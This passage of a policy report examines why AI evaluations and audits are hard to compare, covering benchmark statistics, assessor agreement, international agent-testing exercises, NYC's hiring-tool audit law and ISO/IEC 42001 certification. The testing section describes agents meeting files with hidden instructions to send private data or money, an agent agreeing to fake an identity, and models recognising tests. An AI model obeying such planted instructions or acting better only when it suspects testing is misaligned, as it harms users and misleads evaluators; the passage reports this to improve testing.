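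The formula also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger set. A developer that runs the same 200 questions fifty times will learn very precisely how its model does on those 200, but much less about how it would do on others. NIST's *New Report* introduced AI 800-3, a publication on this subject. According to Future Ethics's summary, NIST found that evaluators confuse accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general, and often calculate confidence intervals that don't match the figure they are reporting. NIST suggests a statistical model that separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the language models. It tested this method on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks, and reported that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

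Good elicitation practice increases the noise because it leaves fewer questions for the final score. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for their reported scores will get inflated results, so the International Network recommends separate sets for tuning and reporting. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for early experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. On a 500-question benchmark, that might leave 100 questions for the final result. At a score of 80%, the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 4. The International Network treats these percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more, but small benchmarks cannot easily support both careful tuning and a precise result.

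### The same accuracy with different consequences

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026) gives public bodies a reason to check whether two systems with equal accuracy on the same questions are interchangeable. In April 2026, Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, then compared its labels with those of human coders. She set the model up in eight reasonable ways. For example, one version saw no worked examples and another reasoned before answering.

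Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the eight versions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the version. In one question, an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis. Five versions labelled it law and crime, and three labelled it social welfare. Three versions also swapped the two largest topics, so a report on what Parliament cared about most would have had a different main finding.

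Yorke then applied a single rule for human review, which sent a person any label with a confidence score below 0.99. The share of labels flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across versions, or from about 11 to about 490 checks on 1,200 questions. In the default version, the rule flagged 36.0% of labels, and the remaining labels were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for the full set. In the version that flagged 0.9%, the remaining labels were barely more accurate than the full set.

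Some of this may come from how she extracted the scores. Her program read the model's confidence at one chosen point in the output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in the label. The experiment also covered only one task and one model family. It does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, or that other systems would vary as much. But an agency could easily make the same choice without noticing, and its published rule would still be "outputs below 0.99 go to a human". A threshold is comparable only if developers also report how they calculate the score and how many cases the threshold sends to a human.

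The choice of test items also affected accuracy. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight versions agreed, the default version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, with no change to the labels. A developer that drops "ambiguous" items before reporting could raise its reported accuracy by as much.

Agreement between the versions did not prove that they were accurate. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Because all eight ran on the same model, they could easily make the same mistake. The human coders may also have been wrong in some of these cases.

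### How far assessors agree

Many parts of an impact assessment have no human-coded answer to check against. An assessor reads the documents and decides that a risk is "high" or a safeguard "adequate". The best available check is for a second assessor to rate the same systems independently.

Simple agreement overstates how well this works, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

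κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors rate 100 AI systems as high or low risk and agree on 80 of them. If each calls half the systems high risk, they would agree on 50 by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If each assessor instead calls only 10 of the 100 systems high risk, and they again agree on 80, kappa falls to −0.11. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, since both would usually say "low" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The assessors agree that 80 systems are low risk, but they don't agree on any high-risk system. A certification scheme could advertise "80% agreement between assessors" in either case.

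In October 2026, Huang, Halak and Kang reported real figures in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, which aims to take as much judgement as possible out of security assessment. An assessor looks in specified files for evidence of each safeguard, such as a list of software components, and scores it from 0 to 3 against a written rubric. A program then works out how feasible various attacks would be. Huang and colleagues proved formally that the program always gives an answer, and that strengthening a safeguard never makes an attack look easier.

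People still assigned the scores that went into the program. Two assessors separately scored 15 safeguards in each of two open-source projects, or 30 scores each. They gave the same score in 60.0% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%, with a kappa of 0.41.

Huang and colleagues also report versions of kappa that give partial credit for near misses. Linear weights, which penalise a disagreement in proportion to its size, give 0.58. Quadratic weights, which penalise small disagreements less, give 0.73. Both values and the unweighted kappa describe the same 30 pairs of scores, so readers need to know the weighting to interpret a kappa.

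Giving partial credit for near misses makes sense on an ordered scale, but a near miss can still change the result. Six of the twelve disagreements were between 0 and 1. Under the program's rules, a core defence that scores 0 puts the attack in the most feasible band, whereas a score of 1 can keep it one band lower. Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have mostly local effects on the results.

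The assessors mostly disagreed where a project's documents described a practice but no file proved that anyone followed it. In the worst case, one assessor gave a project 0 for vulnerability scanning and the other gave it 2. Impact assessments rely heavily on this sort of evidence. A CV-tool company may write that recruiters "review all rejections", and one assessor will accept the sentence while another asks for the logs. Huang and colleagues settled doubtful cases by taking the lower score, and they think the rubric should require more specific evidence for these safeguards. Their sample had only 30 scores, so the simple standard error on the 60% agreement is 9 percentage points. Even so, looser methods may produce less agreement, because this rubric told assessors which files to open.

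### A shared benchmark

The most direct way to keep test conditions the same is for one organisation to write, run and mark the test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, does this with AILuminate, whose first version came out in December 2024. It tests chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons published 12,000 of the English prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 hidden for the official test. A set of AI models marks the answers as acceptable or not.

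The chatbot receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades depend on how it compares with a reference built from smaller, freely available models. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers, regardless of the reference's results.

AILuminate sets the harm, the items, the scoring and the threshold, and its 12,000 prompts keep the sampling error small, so the main uncertainty is in the marking. A limit of 0.1% allows a chatbot about 12 unacceptable answers in 12,000. If the marking models wrongly failed just 0.5% of good answers, they would add about 60, five times the limit. Comparing relative grades over time also needs care, because a chatbot's grade could change when MLCommons changes the reference, even if the chatbot stayed the same.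 AILuminate uses single prompts, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations or as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email.

### What governments found when they tested together

Governments have tried a different approach, in which several testing bodies run the same exercise and compare their findings. The International Network began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an early joint exercise in which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

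A later exercise tested two models as agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. Depending on the language, the larger model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%.

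The testers cared more about the method than the scores, and they found many problems with it. Each language had 156 tasks, so a 2-point gap amounted to about three tasks. At a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is 4 points. The testers ran each model only once in each language.

Marking was a bigger problem. Two AI models marked the agents' work alongside human annotators. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In some tasks, an agent began a malicious job and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent because it had started the job, but some of the AI markers passed it because the job was unfinished. The AI markers were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so testers could not correct the scores by subtracting a constant. Because a marker can be wrong about a third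 of the time, results from developers that use different markers are not comparable.

Human annotators did not always agree either. They differed over whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. In doubtful cases, some preferred to choose "pass" or "fail", while others marked the task as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before marking starts.

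In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea tried a tighter comparison. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three models 12 routine office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. They tested whether the agents, with nobody attacking them, would do the job and keep sensitive information from people who shouldn't see it. Each country's institute ran each task ten times per model. The two institutes used the same models, scenarios, marking criteria and AI marker, but built their testing software separately.

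On the six scenarios designed in Singapore, the results were:

| Model | Fully correct: Singapore / Korea | Fully safe: Singapore / Korea | Both: Singapore / Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% / 41.7% | 51.7% / 56.7% | 16.7% / 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% / 35.0% | 100% / 98.3% | 58.3% / 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% / 43.3% | 55.0% / 47.5% | 23.3% / 26.7% |

Model B was the most likely to complete a task correctly in Singapore's software and the least likely in Korea's. By the simple formula, the gap between 58.3% and 35.0% is 2.6 standard errors, which would normally count as a real difference. But the formula understates the uncertainty here, because the 60 runs are repeats of only six scenarios. The two institutes' safety results agreed much more closely. Both found that model B almost never mishandled information in these scenarios, and that the other two models did so in about half their runs.

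The institutes don't identify a single cause for the differences. In Singapore's version, the agent talked directly to an AI model playing the user, while in Korea's it had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The two versions also had different limits on how long an agent could keep going, and different copies of the office software. These differences were apparently enough to change a ranking, though they look like minor engineering choices that few developers would think to put in a model report.

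The way a score is calculated could also mislead. When Singapore ran the Korean scenarios, model B met 92.7% of the safety criteria but was fully safe in only 60.0% of runs. A developer could truthfully advertise either number. The criteria-based figure is higher because a run that leaks a password but is otherwise careful fails only one criterion, even though the password has still leaked.

Results are also harder to compare when exercises score incompetent agents differently. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, an agent that couldn't operate its tools failed some of the harmless tasks. Baek and colleagues excluded a safety criterion if the agent never reached the relevant step, since an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything by email. The same agent could therefore look unsafe in the first exercise and safe in the second. Baek and colleagues publish the share of excluded criteria,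 which reached 19.1% for one model, so that readers can spot this problem.

The International Network's July document draws on this kind of experience. It recommends that testers keep full logs, record the exact version of the model and the test, run several trials per item, check AI markers against human judgement on a sample, and report uncertainty. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean that the host is serving a degraded model. The document covers automated tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents, where the joint exercises found the most trouble. It also doesn't specify which steps a tester with little money should do first.

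### NIST's drafts and testing programmes

NIST is working on several parts of the problem, mostly through voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft called AI 800-2, and the agency took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The International Network's document relies heavily on this draft and was still citing it in July.

Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), opened for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", which is now a subject heading on NIST's website. Uplift studies need common methods at least as much as exams do, because their results depend on who takes part, how long they have and what the comparison group may use.

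NIST is also helping to produce tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a data and testing company, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October, its first through a partnership with NIST's AI centre. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

NIST uses what it calls "zero drafts" to turn guidance into formal standards. It writes a first version with public comments, then proposes it to a private-sector standards body as a voluntary standard. One zero draft covers testing and evaluation, so a company that says it "follows NIST" on testing may mean a draft, and a reader should ask which draft and version.

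### The case against fixed tests

As models improve, a fixed benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and it can no longer separate them. Testers can write harder questions, but 70% on this year's version may then be a better result than 90% on last year's. Running some older models on the new version links the two scales. This costs money and requires developers to keep old models available.

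If a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember answers it could not have worked out. The simplest defence is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers submit models to be run on data the developers never see, with common metrics and scoring. Participation is voluntary, and NIST is starting with three image-analysis tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes four phases of expansion and reports NIST's warning against reading too much into early results from so few datasets.

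Outsiders cannot check the construct validity of secret test questions, so they have to trust whoever wrote them. MLCommons publishes a practice set and keeps the official set hidden, which is a reasonable compromise. Critics can examine the style and subject of the public questions, and a much higher score on the practice set than on the official one would suggest that a model had learned the public questions.

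Some models recognise when they are being tested. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, one agent agreed to create a fake identity and submit an official application, while remarking that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The testers counted at least two cases of test awareness in English for one model and five for the other. These counts include only awareness that was evident in the model's output. The International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without revealing it, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this reliably.

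This is the most serious of the objections. Asking more questions reduces noise, but if one model recognises tests more often than another and behaves better when it does, the comparison will be biased at any sample size. Standardisation may make this bias worse, since a familiar format is easier to recognise. More realistic tools would help, because agents in the joint exercise sometimes recognised a test when imitation software did not behave like the real software. Testers can also search the logs for remarks about being tested and report them beside the score.

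Finally, a fixed test can miss local harms, and translating it doesn't add them. A fraud test written around American bank transfers may not include the scams that people in Nairobi face. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own to Seah and colleagues' exercise. In the same exercise, the smaller model almost always answered in the language of the task for some languages, but only about half the time for Telugu. The AI markers disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The results were therefore least trustworthy in some of the languages where public benchmarks are scarcest.

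### A common core with local modules

The usual proposal is to combine a short common test with modules for particular uses and places. Every maker of CV-screening tools would run the same core test, which might cover error rates, selection rates and stability across repeated runs. Testing for a tool sold in Belgium would add applications in French and Dutch, and testing for one used to fill hospital jobs would add foreign medical qualifications. Buyers could compare all the tools on the core test, then check whether each had passed the modules they need.

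This is a better design than one universal test, provided that the core really is common. NIST's most flexible proposal, the draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does not ensure that. It describes how an organisation can assemble a customised assessment from "events" and tools, much as a decathlon combines different sports. Decathletes all compete in the same ten events, but under NIST's draft each organisation builds its assessment around its own objectives, so two companies could both complete a TEVV-Athlon without sharing a single event. The method may well produce more relevant tests, but it does not by itself make their results comparable.

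In the Singapore–Korea exercise, the two institutes used the same questions and marking criteria but still got different rankings. This suggests that a core should also include testing software, a simulated user and time limits. The exercise also showed a practical way to handle modules. Each institute designed six scenarios that reflected its own concerns, and both ran all twelve. A result that appears in both sets of software, as model B's safety on the Singapore scenarios did, is less likely to be an artefact of one laboratory's engineering.

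Developers alone should not choose the modules, because they will tend to pick the ones their products pass. A regulator or a large buyer could specify the modules for each use, with help from the people the system affects. Module results should also not count toward the core score. If a company averages 90% on an easy module with 60% on the core, it can advertise 75%. A competitor that scored 70% on the core and took no module will then look worse, despite having done better on the only test both companies took.

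## What happened when New York City required a set metric, an outside audit and publication?

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use hiring software to have an outside auditor calculate a standard metric, the software's impact ratios, every year. Employers must also post the results publicly and tell candidates about the software. Researchers and state auditors have since found few posted audits and very little enforcement.

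### Who the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce something like a score, ranking or recommendation. Software that only transcribes interviews doesn't count.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

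Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier sections hires in Brooklyn and judges applicants by the CV tool's score, an arithmetic test and an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, because the score then counts for no more than either of the others. Few recruiters use explicit weights, so many employers could honestly argue either way.

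### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no job with or financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although the employer still engages the auditor. (Whether that is independent enough is a question for a later section.)

For a tool that selects people, the auditor uses selection rates to calculate the usual impact ratio for men and women, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. The auditor leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown but must report how many there were.

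Some groups are very small. In the city's worked example, 17 Native American women applied and 7 were selected to move forward, giving an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must give a reason and still report the group's size and selection rate.

Some tools give scores and leave the employer to decide who goes forward. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and works out the share of each group that scored above it, called the scoring rate. The impact ratio is then:

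impact ratio = a group's scoring rate / the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

In DCWP's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median. The ratio for women is therefore 0.447 / 0.543 = 0.82.

A ratio based on the median can miss disparities in hiring, because employers rarely hire the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The posted ratio is 1.00. If the supermarket interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18% for men and 2% for women, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.11. Before the rule was final, the auditing company Holistic AI raised a related concern in its comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warning that scores clustered in two separate groups could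 make the metric misleading.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The "culture fit" example includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and under Local Law 144 the employer could publish that figure and continue using the tool. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment discrimination law, but Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it.

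The audit also does not have to show that the tool works. A program that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 if there were enough applicants.

### Whose applicants are in the figures

Several employers can share one audit, so a vendor can have a single audit done for all its customers. An employer may rely on other employers' data if it has never used the tool, or if it has given the auditor the data from its own use. An auditor may use test data, meaning anything other than records of real use, only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then include the source of the test data. An employer with three years of adequate records therefore can't rely on test data, but it can combine its records with other employers' and post the combined result.

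Pooling can produce a ratio that describes none of the employers in the pool. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 70 of 300 (23.3%) | 66 of 450 (14.7%) | 0.63 |

The pooled ratio is worse than either employer's own ratio. Two-thirds of the women applied to B, which advanced one applicant in ten of either sex, while two-thirds of the men applied to A, which advanced a much larger share. The pooled ratio therefore mixes any bias in the tool with differences in where men and women applied. An applicant who read it on B's website would think that B's process disadvantaged women, even though B advanced both sexes at the same rate.

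Averaging across jobs can also hide disparities. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes the economist Sarah Bana's example of a model that over-selects one group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, the hiring company from the first section. Across all positions together, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above 0.8. The researchers also tested each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.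 They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data. These popular positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

The study's records end in December 2022, before the law took effect, and come from one vendor that assesses people through online games. Adverse impact is only a reason to investigate and does not prove that an employer broke the law. But the study bears directly on the city's metric, because DCWP's example of a bias audit merges data from several employers into one set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately and note that this may contradict the city's guidance.

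### What candidates and the public should see

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of people in the unknown category, and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

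Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. They can post this notice on their website, include it in the job advertisement or send it by mail or email. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses.

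The rule requires the notice to explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, if one is available, but DCWP says that nothing in the rule requires an employer to provide one. A candidate who objects to the CV tool may therefore have no other way to apply. This is weaker than the right to "opt out" of the tool that the law firm also describes.

An employer that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

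### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

An employer with no audit on its website may use no automated tool, may use one that it has decided the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance", so the study can't show a 95% violation rate. Later writers have not always kept this distinction. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), for example, describes all 391 as "covered employers", though nobody has established that the law covers them all.

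Most results in the published audits looked favorable. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. But employers largely chose whether to be in this sample, and those with poor results had the most reason to stay out. Information was also missing for 20% of the ratios, mainly those for Indigenous groups.

In a second study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months searching for every audit they could find. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

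Searching for the audits took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection of them. Employers posted them on careers pages, in privacy policies and elsewhere, as web pages, slides or PDFs. Some replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared. The team had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

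Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, and missing data was among the main reasons. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 52 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.74. The researchers found that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule when they accounted for the missing data. These are only possible violations, since nobody knows who the missing applicants were. The gaps can be large. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

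For *Auditing Work*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors reported trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law was vague enough for a dishonest firm to pick whichever data looked best. The rules allow some selection. For example, an auditor may leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common bad audits are, but they show how a firm could produce one without breaking a rule.

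### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The report, published in December 2025, called the system "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They remain possible violations because DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully. Even so, a gap of 17 to 1 on the same material is hard to explain by differences of opinion. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when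 deciding whether there was a violation.

The sample probably made compliance look better than it was. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled lists of employers that had already published an audit, and DCWP took the 32 companies from those lists. The review therefore could not find a company that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff placed test complaints through 311, the city's telephone line for public services. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

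DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it had limited resources. Given how the calls went, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers complied.

### What the city changed in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, proper tracking of complaints, more use of the technology office's expertise, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

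Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has since become the department's commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget, staff and technical abilities. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

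It is less clear how much of this will extend to Local Law 144. The department's new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, and Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* describes the division's future work as wage and hour enforcement. The department could ask the same analysts to look for missing bias audits.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. The law does not change private employers' duties.

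### Which failures a better metric would cure

Better calculations would fix much of what the published audits get wrong. Auditors could calculate ratios for each employer and position, use the employer's own cut-off instead of the median, and report how much the missing applicants could change the result. The ACLU, which tracks the audits with its New York affiliate, argues specifically against pooling employers' data, and ACLU of Florida warns that pooling can mask stark disparities at individual employers.

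None of this would help an applicant whose prospective employer never publishes an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and they can often avoid the law by giving a tool's score slightly less weight. A stricter metric may give them more reason to do so. Fixing this requires a broader definition of covered tools, or a duty for employers to explain to the city why a tool falls outside the definition.

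The lack of a register has a similar effect. Employers post their audits on their own websites, and DCWP has no list of who uses these tools. When its inspectors find no audit on an employer's site, they can't tell why, just as the student investigators couldn't. If every employer using hiring software had to file a short declaration, inspectors could at least separate those that claim an exemption from those that have ignored the law.

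Complaints can't uncover every violation, because candidates often learn about a tool only from the notice. If an employer breaks the law by omitting the notice, candidates may not know they have anything to complain about. Better telephone routing will help candidates who already know about a tool, but the city would have to look for the other violations itself.

The rules set requirements for calculating and publishing the ratio, but no pass mark for the tool's results. A more accurate ratio would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to decide what happens when it is 0.6.

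But a pass mark would be risky with the present metric. If the mark were 0.8, employer B would fail with its pooled ratio of 0.63, even though it treated men and women alike, and the pymetrics pool would pass despite the positions with adverse impact. The city would do better to fix the pooling first. It would also need to settle who is covered, since a pass mark would give employers with bad results another reason to decide that they aren't covered.

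The audits are narrow partly because employers lack data. They cover sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy, which auditors could add if employers had the data, but they often don't. Each audit also examines one tool rather than the whole hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* examined every stage at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant disparity. But the researchers found five disparities at stages in between, including a ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, and they argue that an audit like New York's would have missed them. The comparison is a little unfair, since the city's metric measures who gets past the tool and not who gets the job, but an audit of the software alone would also have missed the choices that the agency's staff and the employers made.

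### What the law did achieve

Before July 2023, a company could decide which figures about its hiring software to release, if any. By November 2024, 116 audits were public, and they reported the same basic quantities for the same groups. Gerchick and colleagues could therefore combine them into one dataset, which anyone can use. The law also requires audits to report how many applicants each ratio is based on and how many were left out, so outsiders can see when a reassuring figure is based on 17 people or when many applicants are missing.

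Because the audits were public, the Comptroller's staff could also check the regulator's work. They repeated DCWP's review and found 17 problems where the department had found one. Without the published audits, nobody would have known about the discrepancy.

Supporters of hiring software also argue that human screening is no better documented. One commenter on the draft rule pointed out that a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds leaves no record of why the applicant was rejected. This is a fair reason not to compare the tools with an imaginary unbiased recruiter, but it is a weaker argument against auditing them, because software leaves records that an auditor can check.

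The law also burdens employers beyond the auditor's fee. NYU Langone, a hospital group that received 368,536 applications in one year, objected that ten business days' notice would delay urgent hiring.

It is unknown whether any applicant was treated more fairly, because none of these studies compared hiring before and after the law. Some employers may have dropped a biased tool after seeing the auditor's figures, but researchers searching their websites would have recorded only that no audit was posted.

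Other legislators have borrowed only parts of the law. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) traces Connecticut's new rules on automated hiring, which take effect in October 2027, to laws such as New York's. Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses, but it won't require a bias audit. An employer that tests for bias anyway can offer the results as evidence if someone accuses it of discrimination.

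## How does certification work, and what does a certificate show?

In New York, auditors calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios and employers publish them, but nobody decides whether the tool passes. Certifiers do make a pass-or-fail decision, and how useful it is to a buyer depends on what they examined. The main international standard for AI certification, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI, so a certificate against it is evidence about the company's procedures and only indirect evidence about its products. Other schemes certify products directly, but those products may change every few months.

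### Who stands behind the certificate

Suppose the company that makes the CV tool wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show the supermarket. ISO and IEC wrote the standard, but they don't certify anyone. Certification bodies, many of them commercial firms, do that under rules ISO and IEC also write. The general rules, ISO/IEC 17021-1, apply to every kind of management system, from quality to food safety. They cover how certifiers plan an audit, who decides whether to grant a certificate and how long it lasts. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifying AI management systems.

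An accreditation body checks that the certifier follows these rules. Its assessors read the certifier's files and watch its auditors at work with a client. ANAB does this in the United States and UKAS in Britain.

Accreditation bodies also assess one another. Those that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement and accept each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A supermarket in Belgium can then rely on an American certifier without asking for a second audit. Each signatory is recognised only for the kinds of certification in which others have assessed it, so the supermarket should check that the body that accredited the certifier is recognised for AI management systems.

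The number of accredited certifiers is growing. The audit firm Schellman was the first certifier ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and another American firm, Aprio, gained accreditation in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that an employee cannot hold a certificate as proof of personal skill, because the standard applies to management systems, not people.

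### One company's route through ISO/IEC 42001

The software company starts by writing a scope statement. If it chose "development and support of the CV-ranking tool at the Leeds office", the scope would leave out its other product, a chatbot that interviews applicants, but the company could still truthfully call itself certified. The scope also depends on the company knowing which AI it has. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an independent guide to the standard, warns that companies' inventories of the models in scope are typically incomplete.

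The company then carries out its risk and impact assessments. For each of the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, it records whether the control applies and why. After that, it runs an internal audit, and its managers review the results.

The certifier's audit has two stages. In the first, auditors review the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, usually on site, they interview staff and compare the company's records with its written procedures. They might pick five recent releases of the CV tool and ask who approved each one and what that person had read beforehand.

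Because auditors work from samples, they can miss failures. Suppose the company made 40 releases and skipped the impact assessment for 4 of them. An auditor who picks 5 releases at random has a 57% chance of picking none of the 4:

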